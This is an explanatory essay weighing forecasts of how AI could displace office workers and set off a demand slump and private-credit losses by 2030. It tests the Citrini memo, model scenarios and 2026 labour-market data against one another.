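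Their argument rests on a contrast between AI and earlier office technology. A company that bought laptops in the 2000s still needed analysts to use them, because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English and expect a result. In their hypothetical, an AI system in 2030 finishes any junior task 20% faster and 10% better than a person, for $10,000 a year. A manager may like the junior staff and doubt the system, but a competitor that adopts it would have lower costs.

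Competition has much less effect in Laine's own scenario, where managers keep their staff for years. The essay has no dates, so both accounts could be right if firms spend a long time in the first two stages. Drago and Laine also list things that could slow the process, including regulation, unions, sceptical investors, weak competition and the absence of a recession. They expect software engineers to be replaced before other staff of the same seniority, and senior people in trades that depend on prestige or personal relationships to keep their jobs longest.

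They pay less attention to the problem for the firm, which will eventually run short of experienced people if it stops training beginners. It can hire them from competitors, but not if the competitors have stopped training beginners too. A firm that cuts graduate recruitment is therefore betting that AI will be able to do senior jobs before its current senior staff retire. If AI can't, the firm will have to start recruiting graduates again.

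### Whether new jobs follow

In earlier upheavals, displaced workers moved to jobs that the new machines could not do. Citrini argues that this will fail with AI because AI is a general intelligence that keeps improving at the jobs they would move to. A programmer who retrains to supervise AI agents, for example, might find that an agent can do the supervising.

The memo's second claim is that displaced professionals take gig work and push down pay there. One of its characters, a product manager on $180,000 a year, ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. If a city has 10% more drivers and the same number of passengers, each driver gets about 9% fewer rides, so existing drivers lose income even though their own jobs have not been automated.

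The opposing case is that printing, steam, electricity, farm machinery and the internet all raised fears of mass unemployment, and each time new industries eventually employed more people than the old ones had lost. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes Goldman Sachs' judgement that such predictions have "a long history but a poor track record". The bank expects AI to add about half a percentage point to unemployment while workers adjust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years.

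Economists often use bank tellers as a historical example of automation. Cash machines took over the teller's most common task, yet the number of American tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. The economist David Autor, drawing on research by James Bessen, explained in 2015 that a city branch needed over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. This made branches cheaper to run and, with the help of looser regulation, banks increased the number of city branches by over 40%. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling loans and dealing with customers' problems. Teller numbers have fallen since 2010, as customers moved to banking on their phones.

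Tellers kept their jobs for as long as they did because cash machines could not do all of their work, and because customers wanted more banking when it became cheaper. Citrini accepts this history but disputes that AI will leave work that only people can do. Anton Korinek, an economist who has studied automation for years, told Transformer that intelligent machines could learn any newly invented job more efficiently than people, leaving "nothing to switch to". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said that fast-improving AI might end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". Sceptics reply that much work needs robots that do not exist. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or greatly help with only about 5% of jobs in the next ten years.

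Drago and Laine worry more about wages than about the number of jobs. They think there may always be something for people to do, but it may not pay enough to live on. They take three mechanisms for this from the researcher Matthew Barnett. First, AI adds so much labour that extra labour of any kind becomes less valuable than extra capital. Second, owners of things that nobody can make more of, such as land, take a growing share of what the economy produces. Third, an AI that costs less to run than a person costs to feed can drive pay below what people need to live.

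Guy Berger, who writes a newsletter on the labour market, objects that stories like Citrini's rarely explain who gets the extra output. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) argues that forecasts of very fast growth with mass unemployment focus on what AI can supply and neglect what people will demand. If machines make much more of everything, somebody has to buy or use it, and part of that spending would normally employ people. Citrini answers that the output never reaches households as income.

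### Three scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) expresses several of these disagreements as numbers that readers can change. The Anthropic Institute published it in September, and one of the five authors, Peter McCrory, is Anthropic's head of economics. The paper covers the United States up to the start of 2030 and describes three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

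In the model, the economy consists of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and people or machines perform each task many times. A fraction *m* of all tasks is within AI's reach, and firms use AI on a fraction *d* of the occasions when those tasks come up, so AI performs *m* × *d* of the economy's work. Each use brings a productivity gain *a*, measured in logarithms. The rise in productivity for the whole economy is then roughly

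0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*,

where 0.6 is the labour share. In the middle scenario, *m* is 0.30, *d* is 0.40 and *a* is 0.45, which gives 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, partly because the higher return on capital leads investors to build more of it.

The effect on jobs depends on how much of AI's work replaces workers rather than helping them, and on how many new human tasks appear for each task AI takes over. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but amounted to only about half of them between 1987 and 2017. Banks were opening those extra branches in the later period, when new tasks were already lagging across the economy as a whole. The modest scenario assumes that the recent ratio of one new task for every two automated will continue, and the extreme scenario assumes no new tasks at all.

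The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% are in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), and AI affects only their tasks. The rest include electricians, cooks and drivers. When AI makes cognitive work cheaper, customers buy more of it, but not enough to keep all the cognitive workers busy. Growth also raises demand for the other group's work, so some cognitive workers have to move into those occupations.

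In the model, jobless office workers move slowly into other kinds of work. In the modest scenario, they are only 17% as likely to find such work as jobseekers already in that field, which fits American survey data from 2010–19. In the extreme scenario, they are 4% as likely. Pay also adjusts slowly. The gap between what office workers earn and the lower wage at which firms would employ them all halves each year.

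Firms in the model first cut staff by not replacing people who quit, and lay people off only when that is not enough. In normal times, about 0.6% of cognitive workers quit each month, or 7% a year. The substantial scenario removes only 4% of office jobs in three and a half years, so firms could make those cuts without layoffs. The first two stages of pyramid replacement would look much the same, so they would not show up in layoff figures.

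| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Median of US adults' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| How often firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
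| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% | −4.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

The modest scenario would add about ten months of ordinary growth over four years and barely change the labour market. The substantial scenario would be a bigger event than the internet, with growth above the 4.7% of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Unemployment among office workers would rise by half, but to a level the country has often had before.

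In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of all work and almost half of today's cognitive work. The economy grows by 15% a year, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Total unemployment reaches 11.9%, higher than the 10.2% in Citrini's memo but a year and a half later. The model produces this result without a financial crash, which gives some support to the memo's unemployment figure if AI improves and spreads as fast as the scenario assumes.

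The paper contradicts Citrini's memo on what happens to everyone else, since wages outside office jobs rise by a third in the paper's model. Cognitive jobs equal to about 13% of the labour force disappear, and other occupations take in only about 5%, leaving 8% still looking for work. Electricians and cooks are therefore scarce in a much richer economy, and employers have to pay them more. The model makes it so hard for professionals to switch occupations that they don't move into low-paid work in the large numbers the memo describes.

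The result cannot settle the dispute because, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge, their model leaves out the mechanism Citrini's story depends on, in which job losses depress spending and so cause more job losses. It also leaves out financial crises and rapid progress in robotics. A plumber's 34% rise would look much less secure if Laine's robots arrived in 2030 instead of the mid-2030s.

The paper also cites evidence that displaced workers who find new work have typically lost 10–20% of their pay, with the losses concentrated among people who changed occupation. Only 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who find a job take one outside office work, compared with 28% of sales and office staff. Citrini's product manager, who becomes a driver and loses three-quarters of her income, would be very unusual by these figures. But the figures come from years when other office jobs were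 available, and Citrini claims they no longer will be.

The results for office workers depend heavily on how fast their pay adjusts. If it adjusted at once, the extreme scenario would have only 2.6% of cognitive workers unemployed, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. An economy could therefore have low unemployment while office workers took large pay cuts. If pay adjusted very slowly, their wages would end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed. The average wage across all workers also depends on how quickly investors add machines and data centres. In the extreme scenario, it ends 9.7% higher than without AI under the main assumption, and 9.2% lower if investors respond weakly.

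The model cannot represent pyramid replacement because it treats every worker within a group as identical. For example, a new graduate and a partner in a law firm have the same wage and the same chance of losing their jobs in the model.

The last column of the table comes from a survey of 10,980 American adults by the polling firm Morning Consult in August 2026. The firm asked them when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. The answers were then converted into inputs for the model. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. They expected finding new work to take about eight months, compared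 with the normal three.

About 52% of respondents thought that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees. Some 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, and 40% said it never would. Around 30% thought AI would save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions. The outcomes in the table are medians for that group, who may be more interested in AI than the people who answered "not sure". The median outcome is close to the substantial scenario, but it reflects public expectations, and the public has no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve.

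### Young workers and exposed jobs

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026: AI can do 14% of tasks and firms use it for a tenth of that work, so it does 1.4% of the economy's work. The scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027, so the national employment figures for 2026 fit all three. Researchers have therefore looked at the groups that AI is likely to affect first.

The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University. They use records from the payroll company ADP to track monthly employment, comparing workers by age and by how much of their occupation AI can do. They also control for changes at each firm, so that one employer's bad year does not count as an effect of AI. Transformer reported their earlier result in January 2026 as a 13% decline in the most exposed early-career jobs. In an August 2026 update, employment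 of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

The gap is relative, so some of it may be growth that the exposed group missed. If employment among the peers had grown by 10%, for example, a gap of 19% would mean that the exposed group had shrunk by about 11%. The gap can also open without dismissals, when firms replace fewer of the young people who leave or are promoted. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and Drago and Laine's first stage would produce this kind of large effect on a narrow group of beginners. In the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a regular collection of reports from businesses, many contacts said that even modest use of AI let them leave some jobs unfilled or "skip a recruiting class of entry-level workers".

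Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler offer remote work as a rival explanation. The jobs AI does best are mostly done at a screen, and these jobs also moved into people's homes after 2020. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose experienced staff work from home has a reason to hire fewer beginners, whatever AI can do. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs cannot easily separate the two causes, because the occupations exposed to AI are nearly the same as those that went remote. Hiring trends in exposed jobs that people still do in an office would be better evidence for or against AI as the cause than the overall gap is.

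McCrory reached a more reassuring conclusion in a July essay drawing on 18 months of Anthropic's research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that McCrory compared unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with unemployment in less exposed jobs. The exposed workers had not fared worse. McCrory thinks this is because AI is "stubbornly jagged", strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder. There is no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task, so somebody still has to direct it and catch its mistakes. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

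McCrory's finding is compatible with the Stanford one. Unemployment statistics classify jobless people by their last job, so a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but never got an offer does not count as an unemployed programmer. His comparison is therefore good evidence that experienced office workers are not losing their jobs to AI in large numbers, but weak evidence about people who were never hired. He works for a company that sells AI, but his conclusion undercuts the forecast of its chief executive, who had resumed warning of lasting job losses only a month earlier.

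Berger thinks AI probably contributes to the higher unemployment among young graduates but cannot explain all of it. He adds that software developers' share of American employment rose over the year to October 2026, although AI has changed their work more than almost anyone else's. This fits poorly with Citrini's scenario, which starts with coding. But the share could rise even if firms were hiring experienced developers and few beginners.

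### The memo's markers for late 2026

Citrini also made checkable predictions about the whole labour market. In its scenario, by late 2026 American employers have fewer than 5.5 million job openings, there are about 1.7 unemployed people for each one, and advertisements for office jobs are falling sharply. The first two figures imply more than nine million unemployed, or about 5.5% of the labour force.

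The government counted 7.74 million job openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). That is 40% more than Citrini's ceiling. Openings had risen from a low of 6.9 million in March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026), over the same months when they collapse in the memo. The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) gives 1.09 openings per unemployed person, or about 0.9 unemployed people per opening, roughly half of Citrini's figure.

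Openings in white-collar industries have not collapsed. Finance and insurance firms added 162,000 openings in October, and professional and business services had the biggest drop in layoffs, according to EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). These figures are grouped by industry, not occupation, so a bank's openings include security guards as well as analysts, and they don't show how many openings are for beginners.

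The information sector, which includes software publishers, telecoms and the media, best matches Citrini's scenario. Its layoff rate reached 2.7% in October, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic. But the sector is a small part of the economy, and total layoffs were 324,000 lower than a year earlier.

Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, from 4.5% a year before, partly because fewer people were working or looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) puts the fall in the labour force over the year at about 1.04 million. Economists point to retirements and the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. The number of people outside the labour force who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million, which suggests that the decline isn't mainly due to displaced office workers giving up looking.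 New claims for unemployment benefit had just dropped to their lowest level in more than 57 years.

Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected 90,000 new jobs, and revisions cut 78,000 jobs from the figures for the previous two months. Economists now think the country needs only zero to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, so one bad month means little. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), employers added an average of 70,000 jobs a month during 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025, and spending on AI created work in factories and on building sites. Hourly pay rose by only 3% over the year, the smallest gain in almost six years. Weak pay growth is consistent with Citrini's downshifting, in which unemployed professionals push wages down, but there is little sign of those professionals in the data.

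Workers with jobs are fairly safe, then, but people without one have trouble finding work. Employers hired 5.37 million people in October, fewer than in September, even though they advertised more jobs. The economist Carl Weinberg wrote that this could mean weaker demand for workers or difficulty finding qualified ones, and that "No one knows which." High interest rates and uncertainty over tariffs had already slowed hiring in 2025, and both would hurt young applicants even without AI.

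The economy also grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, so firms have not had the recession that Drago and Laine expect to trigger their third stage. But the Federal Reserve was about to raise interest rates, and Samuel Tombs of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics expected job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because of higher rates and partly because companies would use AI for more of the work people now do.

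## From lost salaries to falling demand and bad loans

Layoffs turn into a slump only if the people who lose their salaries buy less and nobody else buys enough to fill the gap. Citrini's memo tries to explain how AI could cause this without an earlier recession. In its scenario, AI gets better and cheaper, so companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. Those workers spend less, so the companies that sell to them lose revenue and replace more of their own staff with AI to protect profits. Citrini calls this the displacement spiral and says it has "no natural brake".

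Ordinary recessions have a way of correcting themselves. When builders put up too many houses, they stop building, the slowdown pushes interest rates down, and cheaper mortgages bring back buyers. Shops with too much stock stop ordering until they have sold it. Citrini argues that weak sales won't stop AI from improving, so the layoffs won't stop either. Whether the layoffs cause a slump depends on what happens to the money firms save on wages.

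### Where the saved wages go

Suppose Citrini's example firm still sells as much at the same prices after cutting its payroll from $100 million to $70 million. Its staff lose $30 million, its AI supplier gains $15 million and its owners gain the other $15 million. Total income stays the same, but total spending falls because workers spend more of each dollar than owners do. For illustration, assume workers spend 90 cents of each dollar, owners spend 30 cents, and the AI supplier spends everything it receives on chips, electricity, buildings and its own staff.

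| | Change in income ($ million) | Share spent | Change in spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | −30 | 0.9 | −27 |
| Owners | +15 | 0.3 | +4.5 |
| AI supplier | +15 | 1.0 | +15 |
| Total | 0 | | −7.5 |

Household spending falls by $22.5 million, and the extra AI spending replaces only $15 million of it. The owners have $10.5 million unspent. If they or their firms put at least $7.5 million of that into new buildings, equipment or research, demand does not fall. Buying existing shares or houses would not help directly, because that only moves money to the seller.

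These spending rates are close to those economists have measured. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) turns Citrini's two main ideas into equations and cites estimates that people spend about 85 cents of each dollar of wages and 30 to 40 cents of each dollar of income from capital. With 85 and 35 cents, the shortfall in the example is $5.25 million. In Chen's own model, owners spend only 15 cents because of how he wrote the equation, and the shortfall grows to $8.25 million. He acknowledges that this choice makes the spiral stronger.

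The firm could also cut its prices. If competition forces it to pass the whole $15 million on to customers, and they spend 90 cents of each dollar saved on other things, those purchases rise by $13.5 million. Total purchases, measured at the old prices, then rise by $1.5 million. The spiral therefore depends on firms being able to keep their savings as profit. Citrini's own chapters on software and delivery apps describe firms that can't, because new competitors keep undercutting them.

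In Citrini's memo, the labour share falls from 56% of GDP in 2024 to 46% in 2028. At the illustrative rates, moving those ten points of GDP from workers to owners cuts household spending by 6% of GDP. Citadel Securities put AI investment in February 2026 at $650 billion a year, or 2% of GDP, so it would have to quadruple to fill the gap on its own. In the memo it barely grows, with the big technology companies still spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600–800 billion a year. Citrini's slump depends on investment staying near that level, and the memo doesn't explain why companies with record profits and sold-out chips wouldn't invest more.

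Some of the losses would fall outside the United States. India's IT companies export more than $200 billion of services a year, mostly because their programmers cost much less than American ones. In Citrini's scenario, clients cancel these contracts through 2027 because a coding agent costs little more than its electricity. The rupee falls 18% against the dollar in four months, and by early 2028 India is in preliminary talks with the International Monetary Fund. Laine also expects India to suffer early, but for political reasons.

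### Whether the spiral stops

The $7.5 million shortfall is only the first round. Other firms lose those sales, and if they respond by replacing staff, spending falls again. Suppose each lost dollar of sales leads to cuts that remove another 50 cents. The second round is then $3.75 million, and all the rounds add up to $15 million. At 90 cents, they add up to $75 million. The total grows without limit only if each lost dollar removes at least one more, and Citrini gives no figure for this.

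Chen's model tries to supply one. In simplified form, his main equation is

change in labour share = −(work that AI takes over) − β × (shortfall in demand) + (new work for people),

where β measures how strongly disappointing sales push firms to automate. If new work appears quickly enough, the labour share holds steady. If it appears more slowly, the share falls and then settles. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the share heads towards zero unless the government steps in.

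Chen ran the model 2,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In the median run, new work absorbs the displaced workers. About 14% of runs end in a crisis in which demand falls short by more than 30%. That share depends on the range of values he allowed, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. In Chen's rapid scenario, consumer spending falls by 5–12% over ten years, while Citrini has a recession by the second quarter of 2027, little more than a year after the first layoffs.

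Chen's threshold formula also conflicts with his simulations. With the values in his table, the formula puts the threshold at AI capability growth of about 0.44 a year, and new work for people would raise it further. His extreme scenario assumes growth of 0.40, so it should settle down, but he presents it as the case in which the spiral explodes. The paper is therefore more useful for showing what a spiral would require than for judging how likely one is.

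### Checking Citrini's spending figures

Citrini says a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary (non-essential) spending by 3–4%. It also says white-collar workers do about 75% of that spending. Even if 2% of them lost their jobs and stopped all discretionary purchases, the fall would be 2% of 75%, or 1.5%.

The higher figure is possible if the people who lose their jobs have two to nearly three times the discretionary spending of an average white-collar worker, or if the other 98% cut their own discretionary spending by 2–3.4% out of fear. Citrini describes both. In its scenario, the job losses are among the highest earners, and by February 2027 professionals who still have jobs are working twice as hard and spending as if they might lose theirs next.

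Fear is the more plausible of the two, judging by the labour market of 2026. So far, AI has most clearly affected beginners whom firms did not hire. They would have earned starting salaries, and many can fall back on their parents, so not hiring them reduces national spending only slightly. Citrini's numbers depend on firms dismissing mid-career employees with large salaries and mortgages, which Drago and Laine place later in their sequence.

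The memo attributes more than half of American consumer spending to the top 10% of earners and about 65% to the top 20%. According to Chen, estimates for the top 20% run from 47% to 65%, depending on whether researchers rely on household surveys or adjust them to match the national accounts. Citrini's figure is at the top of that range. Chen calculates that if the top 20% lost 10% of their income and cut spending in proportion, total consumption would fall by 4.7–6.5%, compared with 5.0% in the recession of 2007–09. He also gives a smaller estimate of 3.9%, which accounts for AI threatening only part of each group's income.

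Citrini adds that the damage would appear late, because well-paid people can live on savings for two or three quarters after losing a job. In the memo, the calm ends in the third quarter of 2027, when new claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 in a week. Healthy consumer spending in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the memo. The unusually low benefit claims of that autumn are better evidence, because people usually claim benefit soon after losing a job.

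### Ghost GDP

Citrini illustrates Ghost GDP with a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that produces what 10,000 office workers in Manhattan used to produce. Those workers spent their pay on lunches, rent and holidays. The cluster spends nothing, but its owners receive the income, so the phrase is about who gets the money and how much of it they spend. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) uses the phrase in almost the opposite sense, for gains from earlier technologies that hardly showed up in economic statistics.

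The memo uses the idea of ghost GDP inconsistently. In its scenario, GDP is growing fast in late 2026 while real wages fall, which is possible if companies and rich households do the buying. By the second quarter of 2027, real GDP has shrunk for two quarters in a row. Yet a later passage about 2028 says that "the output is still there" and has merely stopped passing through households. GDP measures what an economy produces, and firms don't go on producing things that nobody buys. In a recession the ability to produce remains, but some of the output is gone. Ghost GDP makes sense as a description of the boom, but the recession that follows is an ordinary shortage of demand with an unusual cause.

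Chen defines Ghost GDP as output growth minus growth in total wages. If output grows by 5% and wages by 1%, Ghost GDP is four percentage points. America has already had a lot of it by this measure. Labour's share has fallen by about 19% from its 1960 peak without setting off a spiral.

He also links it to the velocity of money, which is GDP divided by the money supply, or roughly how often each dollar gets spent in a year. In his formula, velocity is proportional to

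0.85 × *s* + 0.15 × (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the labour share, leaving out government transfers. If *s* falls from 0.56 to 0.46, as in Citrini's memo, the expression falls from 0.542 to 0.472, so velocity drops by about 13%.

Chen treats the 36% fall in actual velocity between 1997 and 2025, from 2.19 to 1.41, as consistent with his theory. The fall is far too big for the theory to explain, because by his formula the labour share would have had to halve. Velocity also falls whenever the money supply grows faster than the economy, as it did in 2020, when the Federal Reserve created money on a huge scale.

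### Citadel's reply on demand

Frank Flight's reply to the memo for Citadel Securities treats AI as a productivity gain, like steam power or electricity. Firms can make more at a lower cost. Either they cut prices, which lets customers buy more, or they keep higher profits, which they can invest. Flight then appeals to the identity that national statisticians use to add up GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports.

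If GDP rises, at least one item on the right must rise with it. So output cannot grow while total demand collapses. Flight says a story in which both happen "violates accounting identities".

He is right about the parts of the memo that describe abundant output during a slump. But the identity holds at every level of GDP, including a low one. Suppose an economy without foreign trade produces $100, of which households buy $70, firms $15 and the government $15. AI then allows it to produce $110. Households lose wages and buy only $64, firms invest $17 and the government still buys $15, for a total of $96. Firms cut production to what they can sell, so GDP is $96 and the accounts balance. GDP has fallen 4% even though the economy could produce 10% more than before. Citrini's 2027 recession is of this kind, so the identity does not rule it out.

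Flight also makes an argument beyond the identity. He accepts that the labour share might collapse if firms could replace nearly all workers at a stable cost, but he points out that owners spend part of their profits, companies reinvest part, and the state taxes part. Demand would fall permanently only if redistribution kept failing and investment opportunities disappeared at the same time. He also cites Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would work fifteen hours a week by the early 21st century. Productivity rose about as much as Keynes expected, but people chose to buy more things instead of working much less. This is good evidence that human wants do not run out, but weaker evidence about demand, since a laid-off product manager may want many things she can't afford.

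According to Flight, a lasting slump would require five things at once: much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response from government, almost no new investment, and no limit on computing power. He thinks this combination is very unlikely. A slump of a year or two would not need all five. Citrini's example firm replaces only 30% of its payroll, and spending still falls unless the owners spend or invest 80 cents of every dollar they gain. Governments can also act too late, and firms that are losing customers may delay investment.

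Flight makes a stronger case about whether a slump would last. If owners save more than companies want to borrow, interest rates should fall until somebody borrows to build houses, power stations or data centres. Citrini says that cutting rates to zero would not help, because a Claude agent would still do a product manager's work for $200 a month. Lower rates can't restore her job, but they can revive spending by making it cheaper to finance construction that employs other people. If rates reach zero and firms still don't want to borrow, rate cuts stop working and the outcome depends on what governments do.

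In late 2026, the problem was too much demand rather than too little. The economy was growing at 4.3% a year, and the Federal Reserve was about to raise interest rates, which central banks do when they think spending is too strong. A week before Flight's reply, his firm had predicted that AI investment would push prices up in the short run. Citrini's scenario also opens with a boom, so growth in 2026 doesn't refute it, but the scenario's boom already includes a wave of layoffs and falling real wages.

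### The same premises with a happy ending

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) copies the form of Citrini's memo, its date, many of its sentences and several of its invented headlines. In Bloch's scenario, the purchasing manager gets his 30% discount, ServiceNow reports a bad quarter, job openings fall below 5.5 million and Zendesk fails to meet the terms of its loan, but the economy is booming by June 2028.

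| June 2028 | Citrini's Crisis | Bloch's Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10.2% | 3.1%, after a peak of 5.8% in February 2027 |
| S&P 500 | Down 38% from a peak near 8,000 | Above 12,000 |
| Product manager laid off by Salesforce | Drives for Uber and earns $45,000 | Owns a small software business and earns more than before |
| Private loans to software companies | Defaults spread to life insurers | About $80–100 billion at risk, and no contagion |
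| House prices in San Francisco | Down 11% in a year | Down 3% |

Bloch differs from Citrini mainly in tracing where money goes after a vendor or middleman loses it. The purchasing manager's division uses its discount to hire three people for a market it could not previously afford to enter. Estate agents' commissions drop by two percentage points, which saves the buyer of a $420,000 home $8,400. Across five million sales a year, buyers save $42 billion, which they spend on furniture and renovations. Bloch estimates that an average household pays $8,000–12,000 a year for services, such as tax preparation and insurance broking, that mainly spare it tedious, complicated tasks, and that AI agents save the typical family $4,000–7,000 of this.

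With around 130 million American households, that comes to between $500 billion and $900 billion a year, or roughly 2–4% of consumer spending. This is about as large as the losses Citrini worries about. But much of it is a transfer. The $42 billion that buyers save was income for estate agents, who would also have bought furniture with it. The country as a whole becomes richer only when the agents find other useful work.

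In Bloch's scenario, laid-off workers start businesses. AI cuts the cost of starting one by 70–80%, and Americans file 7.2 million applications for new businesses in 2027, compared with a record of 5.5 million in 2021. The former product manager spends three weeks building a tool that helps small medical practices comply with regulations, and has 200 paying customers within four months. This is the weakest part of his scenario. Many of the businesses people apply to start never earn anyone a living, and other product managers could build the same tool just as quickly and would charge less. The owners of Laine's robot plumbers face the same problem when they can all offer an identical service.

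His argument about prices is better. In his scenario, service prices fall at an annual rate of 8–12% in early 2027, so a standard of living that cost $100,000 in 2025 costs $85,000. Flight relies on the same effect, as does anyone who expects competition to pass AI's savings on to customers. Chen accepts that falling prices could prevent a crisis, but names three things that would weaken the effect. Companies with little competition might keep the savings. Households spend much of their money on housing, health care and education, where AI may not cut costs much. Debts also do not shrink when prices fall.

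A household might earn $100,000 and spend $30,000 on its mortgage and $70,000 on everything else. If its income falls by 10% and its other costs by 20%, as in an example of Bloch's, it has $90,000 to cover $86,000 and is better off than before. If its income halves, it has $50,000 to cover the same $86,000. Falling prices can therefore protect the many people who take a modest pay cut, but not someone whose income drops from $180,000 to $45,000. Citrini and Bloch disagree mostly about how many people are in each group.

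Citrini and Bloch were both wrong about October 2026, because job openings rose. Citrini's scenario had openings collapsing, and Bloch accepted the collapse but expected it to be overcome.

### Software loans and life insurers

In Citrini's scenario, the trouble spreads from shops and offices to lenders. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, and over the past decade they bought many software companies because subscriptions bring in steady revenue. Much of the money came from private credit, which is loans from investment funds instead of banks. Citrini says these funds grew from less than $1 trillion in 2015 to more than $2.5 trillion by 2026.

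Its main example is a real deal. In 2022 the private equity firms Hellman & Friedman and Permira bought Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, for $10.2 billion. A group of lenders led by Blackstone provided $5 billion based on the company's recurring revenue. Citrini puts the deal at about 25 times annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If that refers to the purchase price, Zendesk earned about $400 million a year, and 8% interest on the loan would have consumed all of it. The lenders were betting on growth. In the memo, AI agents answer customers' questions without creating the support tickets that Zendesk charges firms to manage, and Zendesk breaks the terms of its loan in September 2027. The lenders value the debt at 58 cents on the dollar, a loss of $2.1 billion.

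By then, the fund managers in Citrini's scenario have been slowly lowering the stated value of such loans, from 100 cents on the dollar to 92 and then 85, while the share prices of similar companies imply a value of 50. Chen explains that this is possible because private credit funds usually report the value of their loans 60 to 90 days late, and they calculate it with models because nobody trades the loans. In a crisis, the prices of traded loans can fall months before the funds' reported values do.

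Citrini concedes that private credit should survive a wave of defaults, because investors in these funds commit their money for seven to ten years, whereas bank depositors can all demand theirs back at once. In the memo, the big managers say that software makes up only 7–13% of their assets. The weakness is that some of the long-term money comes from life insurers the managers have bought. Apollo bought Athene, KKR took over Global Atlantic and Brookfield bought American Equity. These insurers sell annuities, which provide savers with an income in retirement, and invest much of the money in loans that their parent companies arrange.

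An insurer has to keep a cushion of its own capital in case its investments lose value. An insurer with $100 of assets that owes its policyholders $92 has a cushion of $8. If a tenth of its assets are software loans and they fall to 58 cents on the dollar, it loses $4.20, more than half the cushion. In Citrini's scenario, regulators in New York and Iowa respond in November 2027 by requiring more capital against private loans. Insurers must raise money or sell assets while everyone else is trying to do the same, and the market crashes. Nobody can tell quickly who bears the losses, because the insurers have passed part of the risk to sister companies in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which also have outside investors.

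Bloch's scenario has the same defaults and regulators, but his regulators only limit how much private credit an insurer can hold in one place. He estimates that $80–100 billion of software loans are at risk and calls this a loss rate of 3–4% on $2.5 trillion, but that is the share of loans in trouble, and lenders would recover some of the money. If those loans were worth 58 cents on the dollar, the loss would be about 1.5%. If Citrini's 7–13% applied to the whole industry, software loans would total $175–325 billion, and the same fall in value would mean a loss of 3–5.5%. Investors with no borrowed money could absorb either loss. The danger is greater for insurers with little capital to absorb losses, and it depends on how much of the bad debt a few of them hold.

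Chen agrees that the system has weak points but notes that regulators were already worried about them for reasons unrelated to AI. The Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board had warned about heavy borrowing, loose loan terms and valuations that outsiders cannot check. AI would add a shock that hits many borrowers at once, including some that lenders thought had little in common.

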